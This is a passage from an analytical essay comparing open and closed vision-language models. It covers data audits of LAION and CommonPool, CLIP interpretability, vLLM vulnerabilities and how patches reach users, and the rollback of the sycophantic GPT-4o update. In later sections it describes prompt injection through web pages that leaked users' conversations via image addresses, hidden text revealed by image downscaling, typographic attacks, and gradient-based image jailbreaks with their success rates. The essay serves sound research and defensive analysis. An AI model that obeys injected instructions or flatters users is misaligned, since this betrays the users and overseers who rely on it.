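The training data can show what the model had to learn from. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled nearly everyone visible in that collection. They used a detection program to draw boxes around people and dropped boxes under 30 pixels on a side, leaving about 200 million. Three VLMs then labelled the apparent gender and race of people in a sample. The team trained classifiers mainly on the cases where all three models agreed, then ran the classifiers on the whole collection.

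The researchers next searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and calculated, for each group,

Δ = (group's share of the pictures with crime words ÷ group's share of all pictures) − 1.

A value of zero means that the group appears with crime words as often as expected given its numbers. The value was +51% for Black people and +206% for Middle Eastern people, about three times the expected share. It was −22% for both White and East Asian people. A model trained on these captions has many chances to learn the association.

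Whether it does so is a separate question, which Girrbach and colleagues could answer for gender. They took thousands of words for social roles, such as "sailor", and measured how often each appeared with pictures of women rather than men. They then measured the bias of CLIP models trained on the collection:

*d* = (mean similarity of the word to pictures of women − mean similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation over all the pictures.

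Depending on the test pictures, the imbalance in the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in *d* from word to word. The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. So even with every caption available, the auditor in the example would have only a plausible origin for the fault, and proving it would mean retraining the model on rebalanced data. The labels are also uncertain, since two people who judged race in the same pictures agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the classifier.

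Nobody outside OpenAI can do any of this for the original CLIP, because OpenAI has kept the training images secret. The table shows what an auditor can do with each type of model without special permission.

| What the auditor can do | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send test photographs and count errors | yes | yes | yes |
| Test the model without the provider's filters | no | yes | yes |
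| Read features and calculate gradients | no | yes | yes |
| Fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities | only if the developer sells it | yes | yes |
| Search the training images and captions | no | no | yes |

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which is what an ordinary customer has, is not enough for a rigorous audit. A VLM accepts far more pictures than anyone can test, so black-box tests can find failures but cannot show that there are none. The auditors' choice of questions also biases the result. A developer who knows the questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

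White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient, because auditors can use gradients to find adversarial images. A little fine-tuning can also reveal, for example, whether a VLM that refuses to identify strangers in photographs lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse.

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. For example, an auditor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers all came from one country knows where to start looking for bias. They think a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may give regulators and the public false confidence.

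Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, have more confidence in black-box tests. They want every auditor to have at least black-box access, and they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary. A black-box test works on any model however its developer built it, costs relatively little and exposes no trade secrets. Its results are also hard to dispute because they concern what the system did, whereas a worrying pattern in the training data may never affect an answer.

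Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which they compare to a court's presumption of innocence. Suppose a VLM misdescribes 120 of 1,000 photographs of one group and 80 of 1,000 comparable photographs of another. An auditor can measure this gap without the model's weights. If the true error rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. A regulator who had presumed the system fair could reasonably drop that presumption and ask the developer for an explanation.

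Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that an auditor may need more information to hold anyone responsible. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor with only black-box access can usually prove a disparity, but usually can't explain it or rule out others.

Giving auditors deeper access to a closed model increases the risk of a leak, but Casper and colleagues describe ways to limit that risk. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites, and follow confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly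 try to hire them.

However, such arrangements require the developer's consent. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model in which auditors had more than black-box access and limited documentation.

### What audits of open image collections found

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-400M in 2021 as an open counterpart to the unreleased dataset behind CLIP. It published links to images and their captions, and used CLIP to discard pairs that did not match. Within weeks, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) had audited it with simple searches in *Multimodal datasets*. They typed harmless words, including "Asian" and "aunty", into LAION's search page and got pornography. To check that the search engine wasn't to blame, they also searched the captions directly.

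The word "desi", which refers to people from South Asia, appeared in 34,516 captions. In 11,782 of these cases (34%), the caption or link also contained a term from a short list of mostly sexual words. The list was crude (it included "hot" and "adult"), so some matches were surely innocent. But LAION's automatic filter marked only 164 of the 11,782 entries as unsafe and rated 9,327 of them "unlikely" to be unsafe.

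In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger collections dilute bad material, as some researchers expected. They ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The rate of hateful, targeted or aggressive text was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. This is a relative increase in a low rate, since hateful text made up at most 0.6% of captions in one collection and 0.7% in the other. The classifier also gave a high hatefulness score to a partisan headline about government spending and illegal immigrants, so it may count some ordinary political argument as hate. The result is still evidence against dilution, which would have lowered the rate.

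The most serious discovery came in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image-text pairs. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied largely on hashing, which reduces a picture to a short fingerprint that a computer can compare with those of known abuse images. According to IT World Canada, the researchers did not view the material themselves. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a Canadian child-protection organisation confirmed them where it could. The search found more than 3,000 suspected cases, about a third of which proved to be abuse material (404 Media, *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2024). The true number is probably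 higher, because the team examined only a subset of the files (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023).

LAION took its collections offline at once, saying it wanted to make sure they were safe (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with thousands of links removed. Removing links does not affect copies that people have already downloaded or models they have trained. The Stanford researchers said open datasets are difficult to clean because no central authority hosts the images.

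The clean-up also left demographic imbalances in the dataset. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the new version and examined the 79,902 usable faces. White people made up 50% to 60% of them. Men were overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones. The exact figures depend on the program used to measure them. One program put the share of men at 57% to 61% and another at over 70%, and their results differed on whether Black women were underrepresented.

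Another audit tested the privacy protections of DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its makers knew that it probably contained sensitive data, so they supplied a program that blurs faces by default when someone downloads the images. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of the collection. They ran a second face detector on 100,000 samples and checked by hand the pictures in which only the second program had found a face. The blurring program had missed real people's faces in 854 of the 100,000 samples, which scales up to at least 100 million images with unblurred faces in the full collection.

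Hong and colleagues also looked for personal documents and found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. To find résumés, they searched the text inside images, discarded templates and fakes, and looked up the remaining people online. They matched 168 résumés to real people, which corresponds to at least 136,000 in the whole collection. Some of the résumés disclosed disabilities or the birth dates of the applicants' children. The estimate is a lower bound because keyword searches miss documents and many people have no public profile to check against.

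These audits show that automatic filters, which every developer needs at this scale, fail in ways their makers had not noticed. The audits don't show that any particular VLM would reveal someone's passport number. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so Hong and colleagues could not tell which commercial models had used CommonPool.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns published collections, which makes open developers look worse than closed ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's image collection is cleaner than LAION's or just as bad. Hong and colleagues worry that their work could encourage secrecy, since a developer who publishes data also gives critics and lawyers something to search. This disadvantage of openness is also a reason not to treat an absence of scandals as evidence of clean data.

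### What researchers found inside CLIP

Studies of a model's internals have also uncovered faults. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), an OpenAI team led by Goh examined individual neurons in CLIP's vision encoder to see what made each one respond. Some responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. One, for example, responded to both piggy banks and the text "$$$".

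If the same neurons respond to writing and objects, a written label might outweigh the object it is attached to. OpenAI found that adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, The Decoder reported. OpenAI called these typographic attacks.

The example is stronger evidence for white-box study than for open release, because the company that built the model made the discovery. Once the weakness was known, anyone with a pen and black-box access could reproduce it. But OpenAI did release the version of CLIP that the team had studied, and outsiders have kept working on CLIP's weakness to written labels. In 2025 Lorenz Hufe and colleagues traced it to a small group of components in the later layers of CLIP encoders. These components transmit the content of written text. Switching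 them off made the encoders much harder to fool and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point.

Other researchers have studied how the language model processes images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes a language model trained only on text. Once it was connected to an image encoder, some of its neurons responded to particular image content, and changing those neurons could remove a concept from the caption. In a paper presented in 2025, Clement Neo and colleagues found that in LLaVA, information about an object stays largely in the visual tokens for the part of the picture where it appears. When they removed those tokens, the model's accuracy at identifying the object fell by more than 70%.

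Methods like these could show the auditor in the example whether a wrong description of a person depends on the face, the clothes or the background. Researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small models and simple objects, so their findings about something as diffuse as racial bias would be less certain.

### What closed developers let outsiders see

Closed developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model and the developer's own tests of it. In its September 2023 card for GPT-4 with vision, OpenAI reported that invited experts had found the model inconsistent at interpreting medical scans, and advised against medical use. This was useful, but readers could not check it against the full set of test images. In their later paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered out, which makes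 it hard to compare filters. Developers of open-weight models also omit this information.

OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give researchers free credits. These make black-box tests cheaper but don't provide any deeper access.

Developers sometimes give invited testers more access than customers get. When the evaluation group METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning, which customers don't see in full, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR therefore had more to examine than the black-box auditors of 2023, but far less than it would have had with access to the weights. The developer also decides whom to invite, how long they have and, often, what they may publish.

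Everyone else has to test under the ordinary terms of use. A researcher who wants to know whether a VLM will help someone identify a stranger from a photograph has to ask it repeatedly, and the company may suspend the account for misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or block the accounts of researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. An independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies.

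*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, a channel at every major developer for receiving reports, and a way to pass them on to other companies whose models may share the flaw. Software companies have had similar arrangements for decades. These proposals would make black-box testing safer and more useful, but would not give auditors any more access to the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can test it without an account, and so does not need a safe harbour from account suspension.

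The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, their models and how the models are used. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had all released open weights but scored lower than OpenAI.

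### Whether anyone can repeat the test

An audit is more convincing if someone else can repeat it, and with a hosted model that may be impossible after a few months. The developer can change the weights, the filters or the hidden instructions that accompany each question, often under the same product name. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that developers can do this without notice. For example, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

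Suppose the auditor of the VLM that describes photographs finds an error rate of 12% for one group in March, and the developer measures 8% in June. The developer may have fixed the fault, changed something unrelated or used easier photographs. If the March version is no longer available, nobody can tell which. Some developers offer dated versions that don't change, but they eventually withdraw these too. OpenAI withdrew the preview version of GPT-4 with vision in December 2024, about a year after releasing it.

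Downloaded weights don't change, so an auditor who keeps a copy can rerun the same test years later. Open data is less durable because LAION and CommonPool consist of links to images, which can stop working. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy of LAION-400M made in September 2022, which still had about 91% of the pairs. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of CommonPool in April 2025, two years after its release, 21% of the links failed. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues retrieved only 46% of the images they tried to download from the cleaned LAION. Later auditors will therefore examine a collection that is smaller than the training data and may differ from it in other ways.

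### Weights without data, and access without auditors

Xu and colleagues observe that even the strongest open releases typically come without their training data. An auditor of such a model can measure how strongly it links Black people with crime, find the components involved and test whether changing them helps, but cannot count the captions in the training data, as Girrbach and colleagues did. Open weights therefore let auditors study what a model does and how. Studying why it learned to do so also requires the training data, which is available only for models like Apertus 1.5 and, apart from its encoder, Molmo 2-O.

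Another objection is that few people can afford to examine large open models. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish releasing a model from making it accessible, and they calculated the hardware needed to run two large open-weight language models. In compressed form, Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek V3 needs $256,000 worth of chips. Sending a million tokens to a hosted model cost a few dollars at the time, so many university groups could test a closed model more easily than an open one of similar ability.

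This objection is weaker for most open VLMs, which are much smaller. Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Solaiman and colleagues add 20% for running a model, which brings the total to about 65 gigabytes. That fits on one 80-gigabyte H100, a chip researchers can rent by the hour. Vision encoders are even smaller, and many run on a laptop. Reading a model's features or fine-tuning it takes more memory than running it, so the cost remains serious for the largest models, whose release people also argue about most.

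Even when a dataset is easy to inspect, it may be a long time before anyone does so thoroughly. In August 2022, a user of Hugging Face reported an entry in LAION-5B that seemed to relate to paedophilia. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, one of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. The systematic search came only after another researcher, Alex Champandard, noticed a suspicious caption and alerted Thiel. By then the dataset had been public for well over a year, and developers had trained popular image generators on it.

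Although publication did not protect anyone during that time, it allowed a researcher with a tip and a list of fingerprints to start searching without asking LAION for permission, and LAION could not dismiss the result. Champandard would never have seen the caption if the collection had been closed.

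## How flaws are fixed and whether the fixes reach users

Flaws in VLMs raise the same two problems as the bad links in LAION's image collection. Someone has to fix them, and the fix then has to reach people who already have the old files.

How hard a flaw is to repair depends on where it lies. Suppose a pharmacy's app uses a VLM to read photographed prescriptions, and it reports the wrong dose. The software that runs the model may have confused two customers' pictures or passed the picture to the model sideways. A programmer can usually correct either error with a small change to the code. Or the model may have received the right picture, upright, and misread the handwriting because of what it learned in training. That error is harder to correct because its source is spread over billions of weights.

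### Bugs in the software that runs the model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs a program that loads the weights, receives pictures and questions, and returns answers. One of the most popular is vLLM, which is open source and has over three million downloads a month, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*.

In May 2025 its developers fixed a bug much like the first one in the pharmacy example. To save work, vLLM keeps results for pictures it has already processed and recognises a repeated picture by a short fingerprint. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains that the fingerprint left out the picture's width and height. A picture of 30 by 100 pixels could therefore have the same fingerprint as one of 100 by 30, and the server could reuse the results for the wrong picture. (A CVE number is the catalogue number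 of a publicly known flaw.)

A much more serious flaw, made public on 2 February 2026, let a stranger take over the server by sending a link to a specially made video. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it 9.8 out of 10 and offers no workaround that the company considers good enough. Part of the flaw was in a video decoder that vLLM had taken from other projects, and that part already had a catalogue number from 2025. The vLLM developers moved to a repaired version of the decoder and stopped error messages from revealing where the program kept its data in memory. OX Security could read both changes in the public code.

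The repair was quick. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists 0.14.1 as the first safe version. That version was out by 27 January, when NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-24779* listed it as the fix for another flaw, so anyone who updated at once was safe before the announcement.

Distributing the fix took longer. Red Hat sells companies a packaged version of vLLM called AI Inference Server. Timestamps in the build numbers in NVD's record date the first safe builds of release 3.2 to 27 February, 25 days after the announcement. For release 3.3, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:30089* announced the fix on 25 June, 143 days after the original announcement. Customers still had to install it. The Ohio Supercomputer Center also left the update to its users, telling them in *vLLM versions prior to 0.14.1 are deprecated* to load a newer version.

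Quick repairs can also be incomplete. When a user sends a link to a picture, vLLM fetches the picture, so a malicious link could send the server to private addresses inside the operator's network. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025), from a security centre in Luxembourg, describes this weakness. In January 2026, NVD published a way round the restriction on links, which worked because vLLM used two libraries to read web addresses and they did not always agree on where a link led. The developers' repair still checked the link with one library and fetched it with another. In March, OSV's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) reported that attackers could get round the new check too, and version 0.17.0 closed that gap. The two records disagree about whether the January repair arrived in version 0.14.1 or 0.15.1, which makes it harder for an operator to work out whether a server is safe.

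Some models come with their own code, which vLLM users can refuse to run. But according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, version 0.14.1 ignored that refusal in its files for two models that accept images, Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5. Two earlier repairs had fixed the same problem elsewhere in the program. People who installed 0.14.1 to escape the video flaw were therefore exposed to this one.

Each vision model needs some code of its own, so every new model can introduce new bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes how a one-pixel image could crash servers running Idefics3 models. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144*, videos with thousands of frames could also cause a crash because vLLM, from version 0.7.0 until 0.19.0, limited the number of frames in one part of the program but not in another. Ferris reported in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (October 2026) that attackers could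 use Nemotron-VL to exhaust a server's memory.

Making code open also doesn't oblige anyone to repair it. In October 2026, LMCache, an open-source program that stores a model's intermediate results for reuse, had a critical flaw that let attackers run code on some servers without logging in. No fix existed when The Hacker News published *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026).

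Companies that host closed models need similar software but rarely publish its bugs, so vLLM's long list doesn't mean that vLLM is worse. One flaw in commercial assistants became public because an outsider, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reported it. He found that instructions hidden in a web page could make an assistant display a picture from an attacker's server, with parts of the user's conversation written into the picture's address. The attack didn't depend on pictures the assistant received. Rehberger told OpenAI in April 2023, and OpenAI began blocking the leak in ChatGPT about eight months later, in December, though the fix didn't cover the iPhone app at first. He reported the same weakness in Google's Bard assistant in September 2023, and Google fixed it in about a month.

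### Errors in image processing and prompt formatting

In the second kind of flaw, the model receives something other than what the user sent, though nothing crashes and the weights are fine. Phones often store a photo sideways, with a tag that indicates how to rotate it. vLLM ignored the tag. It also mishandled some pictures with transparent areas, so the model could receive content that was invisible to people, and it read only the first frame of an animation. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) lists 23 affected releases, from 0.11.0 to 0.23.0.

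The flaw has a medium severity rating in the record, but it is a real safety problem for a VLM because someone may look at a picture, find it harmless and pass it on, while the model reads text that the person never saw.

This case fits Raymond's many-eyes argument. The person who reported the flaw identified the lines of code responsible and noticed that vLLM already had a function with an option for rotating pictures, which apparently only the project's own tests used. The repair is also public, so anyone can check whether it works.

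Outsiders have to work harder to find such a mismatch in a closed product. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that several Google products built on Gemini shrank large pictures before the model received them. The firm made pictures containing text that became readable only after the shrinking, but first it had to work out the shrinking method from outside, using test pictures. It recommended showing users the picture that the model receives. Customers could be careful about what they uploaded, but only Google could change the processing.

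Errors in prompt formatting are just as easy to miss. A chat model takes its text in a fixed layout, with markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. A small file called a template produces this layout. If the template is wrong, the model still answers, but its answers are worse.

Outside developers have found many of these errors. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (March 2024) listed eight problems with Google's Gemma, from a missing marker at the start of the text to rounding errors. Unsloth, a small company that makes fine-tuning software, had corrected all of them in its own free notebooks. Users of other software depended on each project to accept the corrections. Hugging Face's software already included one correction, and another was awaiting approval.

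In January 2025 Unsloth (2025) found four errors in Phi-4, a text model from Microsoft. One was a wrong marker for the end of an answer. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that this explained the stray markers he had seen in his own experiments with the model. Unsloth uploaded corrected copies while Microsoft was still reviewing the changes. Not having to wait for the developer is a clear advantage of open weights. But two versions of Phi-4 were then in circulation, and users who didn't follow the news had no particular reason to choose the corrected one.

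Gemma 4, which accepts images, had the same trouble in 2026. Google corrected its templates, and Unsloth replaced all its compressed copies of the model and advised people to download them again, according to *Critical Unsloth Gemma-4 Chat Template Updates for Tool Calling*. Even careful users could be unsure which template to use. In the forum thread *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, one user found that the template recommended in vLLM's guide dropped the model's reasoning when the model used tools. Removing the template solved this, but a reply warned that its absence could cause subtler errors.

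The provider of a closed model applies the template on its own servers, so customers can't choose the wrong one, but they also can't check whether the provider uses the correct template.

### Behaviour learned in the weights

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is a well-documented case of a company undoing learned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and monitored its use over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow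 later on 29 April.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the fix. But OpenAI had used the same central control to send them the bad update in two days. People who run a downloaded model keep the version they have until they choose another.

OpenAI's account also shows how much depended on its own judgement. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so it went ahead. It did not actively announce the update, which it expected to be subtle. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt before and after the rollback to compare them. When a model is downloadable,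 anyone can compare the files of two versions.

OpenAI went back to the old model that week instead of repairing the new one. That worked because the fault was new. If every version of a model has had a weakness, there is no version without it to restore, and someone has to change what the model has learned.

Anyone can try to fix a flaw in an open-weight model. In February 2025, about a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its text model R1, the American search company Perplexity published a version fine-tuned to answer political questions that the original avoided. Fixing CLIP's weakness to written labels took much longer, about four years from OpenAI's description to the repair by Hufe and colleagues. Existing VLMs keep the old encoder unless someone swaps in a repaired one, and whoever does so has to check that the connector and language model still work with it.

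Fine-tuning rarely removes a whole class of attacks. A developer trains the model on examples of bad inputs with the right answers, which makes right answers more likely for similar inputs, but nobody can say exactly which inputs will count as similar. By contrast, a limit on video frames stops every video that is too long, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as the program applies the limit everywhere.

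Under a budget of 16/255, each of the 442,368 colour values in one tile can take up to 33 values, so a single photograph can have up to 33^442,368 slightly altered versions, a number with more than 600,000 digits. The model generalises from its training examples, so it doesn't need to see every version. But an attacker needs only one that still works, and someone with the repaired weights can use the gradient to search for it. The attacker can also switch methods, for instance by writing an instruction into the picture, and the developer then has to start collecting examples again.

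Similarly, harmful knowledge is hard to remove because teaching a model to refuse a question doesn't erase the answer. Casper and colleagues write that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it, so they emphasise filtering the training data. This can't repair a model that has already been trained, and the developer may learn only at the end of a long training run that the filter was poor. Meanwhile, the developer of a closed model can put a new filter around it, as a later section on defences discusses, or replace the model every few weeks.

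### How many users take up a correction

Researchers have good figures on how open models spread but apparently none on how many users switch to corrected versions. Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open models and counted their downloads and derivatives (models made from a released one by fine-tuning, compression or merging). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) covers Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. But researchers can't tell from a download count whether somebody replaced an old copy, added a second one or never used either.

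Download figures give some indirect evidence of whether fixes reach users. theCUBE Research, writing about Hugging Face's figures for the first seven months of 2026, notes that no model published that year was among the 25 most downloaded. The leaders were smaller, older models that companies had already built into their products. One of them, a text model several years old, had about 1.55 billion downloads. Developers can correct an old model's files, so these models aren't necessarily out of date. But people who don't change a system while it works will probably also be slow to replace it when a flaw is found.

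Downloads are also concentrated in relatively few models, which could help fixes reach users. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Correcting a few hundred models would therefore cover about half of new downloads, though not the copies already in use.

Whether users get a correction automatically depends on how they load the model. A program that requests a model from Hugging Face by name normally gets the newest files the next time it checks. Many companies specify an exact version so that nobody can slip altered files into their systems, but this also keeps corrections out until someone changes the version number. People who downloaded a compressed copy from a third party have to wait for that third party to update it, then download it again.

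Derivatives are even harder to fix. Alibaba's Qwen has more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网. The maker of a derivative can copy a corrected template in a minute, but if Alibaba changed Qwen's weights to remove a learned fault, the maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights and test the result. Someone who built a derivative for a course project two years ago is unlikely to do this.

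### Weighing speed of repair against speed of adoption

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much adoption matters. Imagine 1,000 deployments of an open model with a flaw. A fix appears on day 2, and half of the remaining users install it every 30 days. The total exposure, in deployment-days, is

*E* = *N* × (*d* + *h* / ln 2),

where *N* is the number of deployments, *d* the day on which the fix appears and *h* the time in which half of the remaining users adopt it. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so with a half-life of 30 days the average deployment waits another 43.3 days after the fix. Now imagine a closed model with the same number of deployments, whose vendor takes until day 30 but then updates everyone at once.

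| Illustrative case, 1,000 deployments | Exposed deployment-days |
|---|---|
| Open fix on day 2, half of the rest update every 30 days | about 45,300 |
| Open fix on day 2, half of the rest update every 10 days | about 16,400 |
| The same, but one user in ten never updates (first year only) | about 51,300 |
| Vendor updates everyone on day 30 | 30,000 |
| Vendor updates everyone on day 240 | 240,000 |

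The vendor does better in the first comparison even though its fix comes four weeks later. With a half-life of 10 days, the open model does better, and the two are equal at about 19 days. I think the third row matters most. A small group that never updates can cancel the benefit of a quick fix that everyone else adopts quickly, and abandoned servers and derivatives make such a group likely.

Actual repairs have been both fast and slow. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but its first fix for the picture leak took about eight months, which is close to the last row of the table. The vLLM developers had their video repair ready before the announcement, but for some of Red Hat's customers the equivalent of day 2 was day 25 or day 143.

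The formula also treats every exposed day as equally dangerous, which understates the risk of using open software. Attackers can learn from a public repair where the flaw was. OX Security's article explained the video attack in detail to warn defenders, but this also put anyone still running an old version in more danger. A vendor can fix a flaw quietly without helping attackers, but customers may then never learn that they were exposed, and they can't check whether the repair was complete. The two failed attempts to secure vLLM's link fetching are known because outsiders could examine the code.

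Openness therefore helps most with bugs in software and formatting. Central control is most useful when users are slow to install fixes. It also lets a developer replace a fix for learned behaviour each time attackers get around it. These advantages disappear if the developer ignores reports of flaws. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list known limitations, but customers can't verify that it announces every change.

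Some users of open-weight models get part of both advantages by using a hosting company instead of running the model themselves. The host can install a public fix for all its customers on the day it appears. Customers can read what the fix changes, but they have to trust that the host has installed it.

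## What an attacker gains from having a model's weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can prepare adversarial images much more easily, and these images threaten people who rely on a model that someone else runs. The attacker can also change their own copy of the model until it stops refusing requests.

### What the gradient reveals

Suppose a stranger posts a photo of a cat and wants VLMs to call it a dog. This would take a targeted adversarial image, which makes a model describe content the attacker chose. The attacker looks for the altered image *x′* that

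maximises *p*(*y* | *x′*, *q*) while |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *i*,

where *q* is the user's question, *y* is the answer the attacker wants and *p* is the probability that the model gives it. The second condition is the perturbation budget. Attackers often can't know the question, so they need an image that works for many questions at once. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) studies this harder task, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge of the model.

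With the weights, one calculation gives the effect of every colour value on *p*. Each effect is tiny, but there are a great many of them. Imagine that moving any single value by one level in the right direction makes "dog" a millionth more likely. Moving all 442,368 values in one tile by 16 levels, each in its right direction, would then make "dog" about 1,200 times as likely. Moving them just as far in random directions would typically change the probability by only about one per cent, because most of the effects cancel out. Ordinary graininess therefore rarely fools a model, while calculated graininess often does. (In a real model the effects don't simply add up, so attackers recalculate the gradient as the image changes.)

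An attacker with black-box access would need over 442,000 queries to get the same information by testing the values one at a time. Changing all the values at random and comparing the outputs takes fewer queries, but each comparison gives very little information.

### The first image jailbreaks

In 2023, two teams used gradients to make image jailbreaks, images that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, first tried to make text-only models produce chosen toxic words. The best text attack against Vicuna, a chat model with safety training, worked in 8% of attempts. Image attacks had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success) of 100% on every VLM they tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4.

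That test was easy in some respects, since an attack succeeded if the chosen word appeared anywhere in the answer. The starting images were also random noise, so the result doesn't show that the same attack would go unnoticed in a photograph. But the changes were small, and LLaVA needed the smallest. The paper concludes that LLaVA was ten times as vulnerable as the others, though the distortions it reports differ by a factor of only about three to five.

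Images are easier to attack than text because pixel values can be changed in tiny steps, such as a red value from 120 to 121, while words can't. Images also give the attacker far more possible inputs to choose from. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that a small picture taking up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 has about 10^362,507 possible versions, compared with 10^128 for 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

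Qi and colleagues also found that one image could weaken a model's refusals in general. They altered an image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions, many of them on other subjects such as disinformation and violent crime. They checked ten answers to each instruction by hand. The model produced attacks on particular groups of people in 26.2% of attempts with an ordinary picture and 78.5% with the strongest adversarial image.

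Stronger safety training limited toxic output only until the model was attacked. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, a language model with more thorough safety training than Vicuna, gave toxic continuations to 9.2% of a set of provocative sentence openings. When it was given an image prepared using its own weights, this rose to 52.3%.

These were small research models with weak refusals. Without any attack, MiniGPT-4 complied about 36% of the time, averaged over the four kinds of harmful instruction. Carlini and colleagues got one model to advise on getting away with murder and found the advice rather poor, but they expected a more competent model to give more dangerous answers.

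### Doing without the gradient

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) describes a similar attack that compares the model's outputs for randomly changed pictures instead of using gradients. It uses the same 40 instructions, so comparing the two attacks shows roughly how much the gradient helps an attacker. The table gives success rates on MiniGPT-4, averaged over the four kinds of instruction.

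| Perturbation budget | With gradient (Qi and colleagues) | Without gradient (Guan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture, no attack | 36% | 36% |
| 16/255 | 63% | 60% |
| 32/255 | 76% | 66% |
| 64/255 | 74% | 80% |
| No limit | 79% | 78% |

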